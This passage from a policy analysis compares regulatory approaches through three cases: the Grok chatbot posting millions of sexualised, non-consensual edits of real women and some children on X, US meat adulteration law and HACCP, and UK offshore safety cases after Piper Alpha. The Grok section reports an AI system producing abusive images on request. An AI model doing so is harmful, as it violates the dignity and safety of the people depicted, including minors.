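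Parliament passed the offences of creating and requesting these images in June 2025, but ministers did not bring them into force until seven and a half months later. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that some people accused the government of delaying, and that it acted only after the Grok controversy. So in January 2026, a man who used an AI tool to undress a colleague in a photograph and kept the result to himself had probably committed no crime, even though Parliament had already voted to make this an offence.

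The new requesting offence may not cover a private prompt to a chatbot. Under *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, the section of the 2025 Act that contains both the creating and requesting offences, a request counts even if nobody makes the picture, but it must be directed to a person or available to people. A public post asking Grok for a picture meets that test. A user who gets a picture from a private prompt may still have committed the creating offence.

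The law on children was already stricter. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, points out that it is illegal to possess an intimate image of anyone under 18, whether real or artificial.

### What Grok produced

Grok has an account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Interest surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

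Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The *New York Times* reporters ran 525,000 of these pictures through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

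The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about three million overall. The sample included 101 sexualised pictures of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

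In a random sample of that size, chance would rarely change the estimate of three million by more than about 1%, or the estimate for children by more than about a fifth. The choice of definition matters more, because the center counted men as well as women, and included anyone in revealing clothing, even swimwear. Neither team tested the pictures against British law or could know which subjects had consented, so their figures are not estimates of the number of crimes. Even so, the scale was new. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

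The danger was also public knowledge well before December. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind these images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would publicly remove women's clothes in images on X. According to a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), victims had also raised concerns, but the problem drew wide attention only when users sexualised children and the Princess of Wales.

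### Is a bikini an intimate image?

Much of the legal uncertainty concerned swimwear. The sharing and creating offences use the same definition of an intimate state, which includes sexual acts and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. A body part covered only by underwear counts as exposed. The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding.

| What the fake shows, without consent | Intimate image in law? | Reason |
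|---|---|---|
| A naked woman | Yes | Exposed body |
| A woman in her underwear | Usually | Underwear counts as exposure |
| A woman whose breasts are visible through wet clothes | Usually | So does transparent clothing |
| A woman in an ordinary bikini | Probably not | People wear bikinis in public |
| Two colleagues kissing | Probably not | People kiss in public |
| A fully clothed woman with injuries | No | Nothing intimate |

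A bikini can cover exactly as much as underwear, so the definition may include one picture of a woman and exclude another that exposes her equally. A sexual pose might bring the bikini picture within the definition, but the court would have to decide whether people ordinarily see that kind of thing in public.

Some pictures that were probably lawful were also among the cruellest. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok added a bikini to a picture of the body of a woman who had just been killed, and accepted a request to add one with a swastika to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. It is hard to see why a plain picture of a stranger in underwear should count as more harmful than these. The law uses nudity and sex as its test because they are easier to define than humiliation.

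X relied on the law in its first response. Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make "illegal content" would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 14 January he wrote that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal" (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The law firm adds that Grok's terms already prohibited pornographic depictions of people, but that X did not seem to enforce them regularly.

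The same day, X went further and blocked Grok's account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said the tool would stop undressing people in places where this is illegal. A woman's protection could therefore depend on the country where someone used the tool. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate Grok app and website still made sexual content in private.

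### What Ofcom could investigate

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it, and removed it quickly. The penalty can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. If a chatbot makes a picture for one user without searching the internet, and the user can't share it with others on the service, the illegal-content duties do not apply. Ofcom could consider only whether xAI, Grok's maker, had adequate age checks for pornography.

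This gap came from the Act's list of covered services, not from how Parliament defined harm. The standalone chatbot fell outside the illegal-content duties even when it made a picture that was plainly criminal to possess, such as a sexual image of a child. A harm-based definition would have made no difference unless Parliament had also widened the list.

Older data protection law may cover pictures that the intimate-image offences miss, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether the altered image shows her in underwear or a bikini. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and fairly, and whether they built safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

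The European Commission had opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms such as X must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content. These risks also include gender-based violence and threats to fundamental rights, so the Act is closer to the duty that British ministers dropped.

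Ofcom's case against X is moving slowly, with not even a provisional decision nine months after it opened. In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the inquiry to illegal content. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X. X fixed this, so Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children, without making findings on whether X had breached them.

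### What Parliament changed

The government responded mainly by creating more crimes. Since 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing", including a program or an online service, for generating intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who consent to the offence are liable too. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the subject's consent.

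That defence works much like a safety duty. A company that releases an image generator now has a strong reason to anticipate how users will abuse it, as it would under a harm-based rule. But the offence uses the existing definition of an intimate state, so a tool that only puts people in ordinary bikinis is probably still lawful.

Platforms must also take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and Osborne Clarke (2026) notes that people who fail to comply can be personally criminally liable. By July, the Act's separate offence for tools that generate sexual images of children was still not in force. Neither was its offence for pictures that someone has defaced with semen, another form of abuse that the earlier definition had not clearly covered.

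The prime minister promised on 16 February to bring all AI chatbots under the illegal-content duties, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026). When the Act became law on 29 April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be" brought into scope. The change would let Ofcom examine how a standalone chatbot deals with illegal pictures but would give it no power over lawful ones.

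### What a harm-based duty would have changed

The duty that ministers dropped in 2022 would probably have done little about Grok's sexual images. By January 2026 it was already a crime to share fake intimate images, and X had a stronger duty to deal with them than the dropped one. The dropped duty might have applied to some bikini pictures as "online abuse and harassment", but X could have complied by announcing that it allowed them. The duty would not have covered the standalone Grok app.

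If Parliament had required every company offering an image generator to assess and reduce the risk of serious harm to the people in the pictures, Ofcom could have asked xAI for its assessment when the first reports appeared in May 2025. It would not have had to wait for ministers to bring the creating offence into force or for a court to rule on swimwear. The New Statesman (2026) argues that even a basic risk assessment would have identified Grok's capacity to make these images. Ofcom would still have needed to act on the assessment, and its slow progress on the illegal images suggests that this could have taken a long time.

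Such a duty would also have restricted some lawful speech. After British ministers criticised X, Musk posted a picture of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in a bikini, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Mocking a head of government is an old form of political speech, and politicians don't consent to satire. A rule against every sexualised picture made without consent would forbid Musk's post, while a rule against serious harm might allow it. But somebody would have to judge each case under the second rule, which would be hard when Grok was posting about 340 pictures a minute.

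Companies facing that volume will use a blanket rule. X's block on revealing clothing made no exception for a swimmer editing her own holiday photograph or a shop with its model's permission. X adopted the block under public pressure and the threat of enforcement, so the block is some evidence for Donelan's claim that platforms restrict more than they need to.

But her argument is much weaker for these pictures than for most of the 2022 list. If the filter in the earlier example had screened Grok's 4.4 million posts, and all 1.8 million sexualised pictures were harmful, it would have blocked 1.71 million of them and 130,000 other posts. A user whose picture is wrongly blocked can still make the same joke in words or as a cartoon, whereas people whose posts about vaccines are removed may be unable to make their argument. Parliament could have kept a duty that covered only realistic pictures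 of identifiable people, with an exception for satire, and did not apply to lawful opinions.

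## US meat inspection: from "adulterated" to hazard control

British law does not make platforms protect adults from lawful pictures, however cruel. American meat inspectors have long faced a similar limit with salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. A company can sell meat in the United States only if Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspectors have passed it. They must pass it unless it is "adulterated", in which case the company must destroy it. Officials, companies and courts have argued for fifty years over whether that word covers bacteria that cooking would kill.

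The Federal Meat Inspection Act defines "adulterated", and a separate Act on poultry uses nearly the same definition. Meat with an added harmful substance is adulterated if the substance "may render it injurious to health". If nobody added the substance, the meat is adulterated only if there is enough of it to make the meat "ordinarily" injurious. The definition is based on harm, but it also depends on how courts read "added" and "ordinarily", and they can read these words so that meat that makes people ill is still lawful to sell.

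### Why salmonella was not adulteration

In 1971 the American Public Health Association asked USDA to put a warning on raw meat and poultry. It argued that the official stamp misled shoppers into thinking the meat was free of bacteria such as salmonella. It did not ask for inspectors to look for salmonella. They could find it only with a microscope, and one poultry inspector might examine more than 10,000 birds a day. USDA replied that consumers knew raw meat was not sterile, and that it would rather educate them about cooking.

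The association sued and lost by two votes to one. Judge Robb (1974), in *American Public Health Association v. Butz*, held that Congress had meant the definition to cover harmful additives and filthy or decomposed meat, not bacteria that "may be inherent in the meat". He added that "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid", so their cooking did not ordinarily lead to food poisoning.

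The dissenting judge, Spottswood Robinson, thought this was a question of fact that needed a trial. He cited a government survey in which 26% of people knew what salmonella was, 34% knew how to limit its spread, and 39% believed that inspectors checked for it. More than two million Americans a year were catching it. People who have never heard of salmonella may still cook a chicken properly, so the survey does not quite refute Robb. But cooking the chicken thoroughly does not kill bacteria that have already spread from the chopping board to the salad.

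The word "ordinarily" also allows many injuries. Suppose ten million people each cook and eat one piece of chicken one evening, one piece in five carries salmonella, and one cook in a hundred leaves the meat underdone. About 20,000 people will eat undercooked, contaminated chicken, even though 99% of the cooks cooked it properly.

*Butz* was a case about labels, and critics have accused USDA of using it as an excuse for inaction. Food Safety News' *USDA Salmonella and the Cowardly Lion* (2015) argued that "no court has tied USDA's hands". Judge Harold Leventhal, who voted against rehearing *Butz*, wrote at the time that the association could sue again if education proved inadequate. The critics are right that the judges in *Butz* were not reviewing an attempt by USDA to ban salmonella. But to decide whether the stamp was misleading, the judges had to decide what "adulterated" meant, and later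 courts relied on their answer.

### The 1993 outbreak

In January 1993 a doctor in Washington State reported a group of children with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a condition that can destroy the kidneys. Investigators traced the illness to hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, which CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers* calls "chain A". The cause was *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium.

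The CDC, the federal public health agency, counted more than 500 laboratory-confirmed infections and four deaths in four states between mid-November 1992 and the end of February 1993. Washington had 477 cases, 144 hospitalizations and three deaths, and half the patients there were younger than about seven and a half. California had 34 cases and one death, Nevada had 58 cases, and Idaho had 14. The states defined cases differently. The agency later put the total at more than 700 people ill and four children dead in its podcast *Defining Moments in MMWR History*.

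This strain lives in the intestines of healthy cattle and can get onto the meat during slaughter. On a steak it stays mostly on the surface, where heat kills it quickly, but grinding moves it into the middle of a burger. The CDC thought undercooking probably played an important part. A recall recovered only about a fifth of the suspect patties. Under USDA policy at the time, the contaminated beef did not count as adulterated.

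### The decision to ban one bacterium

In September 1994, Michael Taylor, the head of USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), told a meat industry convention that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 as adulterated. FSIS then announced it would test 5,000 samples from plants and shops. Supermarket and meat industry groups sued on 1 November. They argued that USDA should have consulted the public first, that it had no good reason to single out one bacterium in one product, and that contaminated beef was harmful only if people cooked it improperly.

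In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy* (1994), Judge Nowlin refused to stop the testing. He had ruled for the industry a year earlier in a dispute over USDA's plan for cooking labels, according to Supermarket News. In *Espy*, he accepted evidence that many Americans consider a rare or medium burger properly cooked, and that such a burger could kill them if it contained *E. coli*. Consumers needed "thorough" cooking to be protected, whereas the court in *Butz* had assumed "proper" cooking was enough.

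Heat kills both bacteria, so the legal difference between them came from how people usually cook hamburgers. Meatingplace's *USDA Adulteration Provision*, a trade magazine article, called it arbitrary to treat all contaminated ground beef as adulterated "no matter how the product is handled". This objection has some force because a school kitchen that cooks every burger through faces much less risk. But a processor doesn't know who will cook its beef, and the statutory test depends on what ordinarily happens. In 1999, FSIS extended the policy to whole cuts that a company intends to grind or otherwise break up, so a contaminated cut can be adulterated if the company plans to grind it but lawful if the company sells it whole. The article also warned that the policy could spread to other bacteria, and in 2011 FSIS extended it to six more strains of *E. coli*.

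### Hazard control, step by step

Testing finished meat often misses contamination. If one pack in 1,000 is contaminated and a plant tests 60 packs, it has a 94% chance of finding nothing. Traditional inspection, in which officials look at carcasses, can't detect bacteria.

In 1996 FSIS therefore adopted a rule that made every meat and poultry plant write and follow a plan for preventing contamination, as Judge Higginbotham (2001), in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, explained when a company challenged part of it. The method is called *hazard analysis and critical control points*, or HACCP. Suppose a plant makes fully cooked hamburger patties:

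1. **List the hazards.** The beef may contain *E. coli* or salmonella, and the grinder may shed bits of metal.
2. **Find the points where the plant can control them.** The oven can kill the bacteria, and a detector can find the metal.
3. **Set limits.** The centre of every patty must reach 155°F (68°C), the temperature that federal officials recommended for hamburgers after the 1993 outbreak.
4. **Monitor.** Every half hour a worker measures the thickest patties leaving the oven. The reading is 158°F at 10:00 and 149°F at 10:30.
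5. **Correct.** The worker stops the line and sets aside everything cooked since 10:00, which is 2,000 patties if the oven produces 4,000 an hour. The plant recooks or destroys them and looks for the cause, such as a conveyor belt that runs too fast.
6. **Verify.** A supervisor checks the thermometer in iced water, reads the records and sends samples to a laboratory.

The plant also has to show that its limit works. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence. One is scientific support, such as a study showing that 155°F kills the bacteria in patties of this thickness. The other comes from the plant itself and would show that this oven heats its coldest patty to that temperature.

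The plant acts without waiting for anyone to find bacteria or a sick customer, even though many of the 2,000 patties were probably safe. The plant sets the limits and the government checks them, as with the safety cases that offshore oil operators write. The method works less well for raw ground beef, which goes through no oven or other stage that reliably kills all the bacteria, so FSIS added a test of the results for raw products.

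### Supreme Beef

FSIS set a maximum share of samples that could contain salmonella, based on the national average for each product. For raw ground beef, the maximum was 7.5%. If a plant failed three series of tests in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and without inspection the plant could not sell meat.

Supreme Beef, a Texas company, failed the first series of tests with salmonella in 47% of its samples. It failed the second with 20.8%, although its own tests of parallel samples found 7.5%. In October 1999, when the company was about to fail a third time, FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors. The company sued and won, first in a district court and then in the federal appeals court for Texas.

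USDA accepted that salmonella did not in itself make raw beef adulterated. It relied on another part of the definition, which covers meat prepared "under insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. It considered too much salmonella a sign of poor controls. Higginbotham held that "rendered" means something must happen to the meat inside the plant. Supreme Beef blamed the trimmings it had bought, and USDA did not dispute this. The judge concluded that the standard was invalid because it regulated the raw materials a plant chose to buy.

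Suppose one grinder buys beef with salmonella in 2% of samples and sells it with 7%, while another buys beef with 40% and sells it with 20%. The first meets the standard despite more than tripling the contamination, while the second fails despite halving it. The standard was therefore a poor measure of how clean a plant is, and Higginbotham was right to notice that it ignored the contamination in the incoming beef. But the second grinder's customers still face more risk, even though the bacteria came from a supplier.

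Higginbotham also rejected USDA's argument that grinding made beef injurious by spreading salmonella from infected meat to clean meat. He reasoned that salmonella did not make meat injurious in the legal sense, so spreading it could not either. The assumption in *Butz* that cooks would be careful therefore limited what USDA could do about factory conditions 27 years later. The supplier's contaminated trimmings were also lawful to sell.

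Plants still needed a HACCP plan after the ruling, but USDA could no longer close a plant for exceeding the salmonella standard, as CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. The agency had tried to act on a measured hazard, and the court held it to the wording of the statute. The result is arguably fair, because otherwise USDA could have shut a company for selling meat that the law allowed it to buy. Congress could have changed the definition of "adulterated", but it has not.

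### Did infections fall?

Salmonella infections averaged 15.8 per 100,000 people a year between 2010 and 2017, according to FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*. The government's target was 6.8 for 2010 and 11.4 for 2020, and the average was 39% above even the looser 2020 target. In Food Safety News' *Brashears beating Salmonella in poultry needs to focus on serotypes* (2023), Mindy Brashears, a former head of food safety at USDA, said the agency's approach was not reducing infections, even though tests showed some progress against contamination in poultry.

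These figures are disappointing, but they are weak evidence about HACCP. They count infections from every source, including eggs and vegetables. Brashears's own explanation is that some types of salmonella are much more dangerous than others, so a plant can reduce the total without removing the types that make people ill. Better testing can also make an illness look more common. In the 1993 outbreak, Nevada's laboratories at first found no *E. coli* O157:H7 in their patients because they were not using the right test.

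It is equally hard to credit the rule with any improvement, because companies had other reasons to change. The USDA Economic Research Service found that the 1993 outbreak prompted Texas American Foodservice, which makes frozen patties for fast-food chains, to change how it worked. Such outbreaks also still occurred after the 1994 decision. In 1997, people in Colorado got sick from frozen beef patties, and Hudson Foods recalled six lots, according to CDC's *Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections Associated with Eating a Nationally Distributed Commercial Brand*.

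### Salmonella rules since 2023

FSIS eventually tried to classify food contaminated with salmonella as "adulterated", starting with raw breaded stuffed chicken, such as chicken Kiev. Manufacturers heat these products enough to make them look cooked, and many people treat them as if they were. FSIS's *Salmonella in Not-Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2023) concluded that years of clearer labels had not stopped the outbreaks. Leventhal had said this kind of evidence could justify a new case.

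The final decision, FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024), declared this chicken adulterated if it contains at least one colony-forming unit of salmonella per gram, roughly one live bacterium. FSIS argued that salmonella lives on a chicken's skin and in its bones but not normally in the muscle of a healthy bird, so a plant adds it to the meat by cutting and grinding. It relied on a 1980 case about mercury in swordfish, in which a court held that if people introduced some of the toxin in a food, all of it counts as added. The easier "may render" test would then apply. FSIS said the chicken would also fail the "ordinarily" test, because people ordinarily undercook it.

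Industry groups cited studies that found salmonella in muscle and court rulings that cooking destroys it. FSIS's second argument is safer because it rests on evidence about this product and follows the reasoning Nowlin accepted for hamburgers. The first would apply to many more products, since plants also cut and grind ordinary chicken.

FSIS proposed to go further in August 2024 by limiting salmonella in raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, and ground chicken and turkey. The limits were based on both the amount of salmonella, with a threshold of 10 units per gram, and its type, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. The proposal drew 7,089 comments, many about whether FSIS had the legal authority. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, FSIS withdrew it for further study. USDA's *Secretary Rollins Announces New Plan Bolster Meat and Poultry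 Safety* (2025) cited the cost to small growers and processors. An industry representative quoted in American Ag Network's *USDA Launches New Strategy to Improve Meat and Poultry Safety* said the limits would have wasted an extraordinary amount of food with no meaningful benefit to health.

The stuffed chicken decision is still in force, but FSIS does not test for compliance. It postponed testing from May to November 2025, then indefinitely. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) explains that the agency's test method gives too many false alarms. The limit is one unit per gram, but chicken with 0.9 units has a 75% chance of testing at or above it, and chicken with 0.5 units has a 40% chance, so a plant could often fail tests without breaking the law. FSIS had never before used a numerical limit for salmonella in raw poultry. For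 *E. coli* in beef, it only has to check whether the bacterium is present.

The legal status of a bacterium now depends on the food it is in:

| Food | Bacterium | Adulterated? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ground beef | *E. coli* O157:H7 | Yes, since 1994 |
| Raw ground beef | Salmonella | No |
| Shrimp | Salmonella | Yes, according to a 1982 court ruling |
| Ordinary raw chicken | Salmonella | No |
| Raw breaded stuffed chicken | Salmonella, at least 1 unit per gram | Yes, but FSIS is not testing for it |

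Every addition to this list was made without a new law from Congress. Officials can extend a definition that refers to injury as they learn how people cook, which is harder with one that lists banned substances by name. But they have had to make the case for each product separately, usually after an outbreak, and the product stays on sale until they succeed.

In June 2026 FSIS started a voluntary pilot for raw poultry plants. A plant can measure salmonella at successive stages of production, or add a proven control point to its HACCP plan. In return, FSIS may judge the plant on as little as 13 weeks of results instead of the usual 52, according to Food Safety Magazine (2026), and the plant can ask to take fewer of the required samples. Brashears, who is back in charge of food safety at USDA, wants testing to focus on the amount of salmonella and the most dangerous types, as ProFood World's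 *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* reported in August. The food-poisoning lawyer Bill Marler, in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, objects that the pilot "measures. It does not decide." A participating plant that finds a lot of salmonella on its raw chicken can still sell that chicken.

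## Offshore oil after Piper Alpha: from following rules to showing safety

Britain's offshore oil regulator can do more about a lawful hazard than American meat inspectors can. A platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted its *safety case*, a document in which the operator argues that the main dangers are under control. The regulator can refuse even if the operator has broken no specific rule. Britain began to require safety cases offshore after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, but much of the thinking behind them came from an earlier inquiry into ordinary workplaces.

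### Robens and the limits of rules

In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead a review of workplace health and safety. His committee's 1972 report, which Payne (2018) reproduces in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, concluded that there was "too much law". Nine groups of statutes came with nearly 500 sets of detailed rules, including some for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. Yet about five million people, including workers in schools, hospitals and airports, had no statutory protection.

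The committee also had figures on how much harm the rules missed. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months, during which there were 270 reportable accidents. Only 50 involved clear breaches of regulations, so an inspector limited to clear breaches could not have acted on the other 220. The inspectors did not think more rules would have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

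Robens wanted the state to write fewer detailed rules and companies to take more responsibility for managing danger. Not everyone trusted this approach. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee seems to have quickly dismissed the trade unions' request for more inspectors and higher fines. The committee also called apathy the main cause of accidents, which some readers took as blaming the victims. Robens himself was a controversial choice to chair the committee because of his behaviour after the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when one of the Coal Board's waste tips buried a village school.

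Parliament adopted the central idea anyway. Section 2 of the UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer who ignores an avoidable danger can therefore break the law even if no regulation mentions that danger. As a result, a law-based definition of risk would cover far more harmful conduct in a country with a general duty like this than in one with only a list of prohibitions.

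Employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the courts had already defined "reasonably practicable" in a 1949 case about a coal mine. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the test. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only by proving that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

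### Why offshore inspectors kept to the rules

Barrell (1992) explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that Parliament had passed a separate Act for offshore installations in 1971, a year before Robens reported, and that ministers made separate sets of regulations under it. The general duty in the 1974 Act later applied offshore too, but the Department of Energy, not HSE, inspected the platforms. The department was also responsible for oil production, which some saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

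The department's inspectors visited each platform regularly and checked a sample of its equipment and procedures. Other bodies were responsible for some checks. When an MP asked in July 1988 about structural fire safety on Piper Alpha, for example, a minister replied that this was a matter for the platform's certifying authority (Hansard (1988)). No one in government was responsible for checking whether the operator understood everything that could destroy the platform.

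### Piper Alpha

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum. Vielvoye (1990) summarised Cullen's findings in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. Much of the wreckage stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died, so Cullen had to choose the most likely of several explanations for the first leak.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a light liquid fuel that comes up with natural gas. On 6 July 1988 one was out of use for maintenance. Workers had removed a safety valve from its pipework and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. Like other operators, Occidental used *permits to work*, forms that authorise a job and are meant to stop it from conflicting with other work. But the permit system failed that evening, and nobody told the night shift that the valve was missing. When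 the working pump stopped, they tried to start the other one, and condensate escaped and exploded.

The explosion cut off the main power and disabled the control room. The fire pumps did not start automatically because Occidental kept them on manual control while divers were in the water, and had ignored a recommendation to change this. Even if the pumps had run, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads, a fault the company had long known about.

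Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Claymore and Tartan, which kept producing after the first explosion. Their managers were badly prepared for an emergency on Piper Alpha. The oil and gas lines at the burning platform then ruptured one by one. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, the flames were about 200 metres high, and at its peak the fire released energy three times as fast as the whole United Kingdom was using it.

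Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block and waited. Nobody systematically tried to lead them out, and the fire made it impossible to use the lifeboats or a helicopter. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped into the sea.

#### What the inspectors had seen

The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". They had missed several obvious deficiencies. Poor communication between shifts had already drawn criticism after a worker's death in September 1987.

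The type of rule was only part of the problem. The department had too few inspectors and gave them poor guidance, and better-staffed inspections might have found the blocked sprinklers even under the old system. But Cullen doubted that this type of inspection could ever have effectively checked how an operator managed safety. Occidental had policies and a permit system on paper, and an inspector could confirm that both existed without learning that people weren't following them.

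Unions and the Labour Party called for a prosecution, but none followed, so a regulator that waited for a court to find a breach before acting would never have acted. The lack of a prosecution doesn't prove that Occidental had obeyed the law.

### What a safety case has to show

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. HSE took over offshore safety, and new regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every installation. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation without a case that HSE had accepted. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how the system worked.

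A safety case for Piper Alpha would have started with the ways many people could die, such as a gas explosion, a fire fed by a neighbouring platform's pipeline or smoke in the accommodation block. The operator would have had to estimate how likely each was and how many people it would kill, then show that its equipment reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable and that its management could keep it that low. A permit system would have counted in the operator's favour only if it could show that the system was adequate and that someone was checking it. The operator would also have had to provide a refuge where the crew could survive while their managers decided whether to evacuate. Operators must update their safety cases when circumstances change.

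The approach resembles the hazard-control plans of American meat plants, but on British platforms the regulator has to accept the whole argument before work can continue. HSE's specialists read each case and send the operator written notes on any problems. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about faults that operators had to fix before acceptance, and 575 about faults that might prevent it. In a sample of notes, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and 15% management. In response, operators made changes such as installing or modifying equipment and improving fire protection on escape routes.

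HSE's acceptance of a safety case means that the document contains a reasoned case. According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, acceptance is a professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". The operator remains responsible for the platform.

Regulation still included specific rules. Almost immediately after the disaster, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines or move existing ones to safer positions. The danger and the way to reduce it were already known, so there was little to gain from asking each company to work them out again. Cullen himself thought the law should still prescribe detailed measures in some areas.

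### How much safety is reasonable?

Most decisions about what is reasonably practicable rest on *good practice*, the precautions that HSE already recognises as enough for a given danger. For new or complicated dangers, an operator may have to compare costs with benefits. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of it is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist values each death prevented at £1.25 million, each serious injury at £140,000 and each slight one at £11,000:

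> (20 × £1,250,000 + 40 × £140,000 + 200 × £11,000) × 1/100,000 × 25 = £8,200

In an ordinary comparison, the company would spend up to £8,200 to remove the risk. But the law excuses the company only if the cost is *grossly* out of proportion to the benefit, so the checklist multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor". The factor is 10 for an accident this serious, so the company might have to spend about £82,000.

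The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can look up. Suppose a £10 million valve would prevent a fire that would kill 100 people on a platform with 20 years left to run. The table shows the most the operator would have to spend, using the same value for a life and ignoring injuries.

| Estimated chance of the fire | Benefit of the valve | Limit with a factor of 3 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
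|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | £2.5 million | £7.5 million | £25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | £250,000 | £750,000 | £2.5 million |

The operator has to buy the valve in only one of the four cases. Experience won't show which estimate is right, because even at the higher risk the platform has a 98% chance of running for 20 years without a fire. The law doesn't fix the factor either. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it, and mentions a rule of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

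Supporters of law-based definitions could fairly object that this is the open-ended judgement they want to avoid, and that the company paying for the valve makes the first estimate. HSE limits the operator's discretion. Operators have to test how the answer changes with the assumptions, and they cannot use the calculation to avoid good practice or as their only argument. They also cannot count oil that stays in the field during the work as lost production, since they can still sell it later.

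### Did the platforms become safer?

HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the estimated risks on 13 installations before and after the improvements promised in their safety cases. Expected deaths fell from 4 to 1.19 a year, about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These figures are predictions from the operators' own safety cases, and HSE chose the 13 because they contained enough figures to compare. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Companies had started to make changes straight after the disaster, and some acted early because they expected Cullen's recommendations to become law. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten gave more credit to Cullen's report.

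Comparing Britain with other countries would not settle the matter either, because 15 of 16 oil companies said the regulations had also improved their operations abroad. Britain has had no offshore disaster as deadly as Piper Alpha since 1988, but even if the risk had stayed at one such disaster every 50 years, there would have been a 46% chance of none in the next 38.

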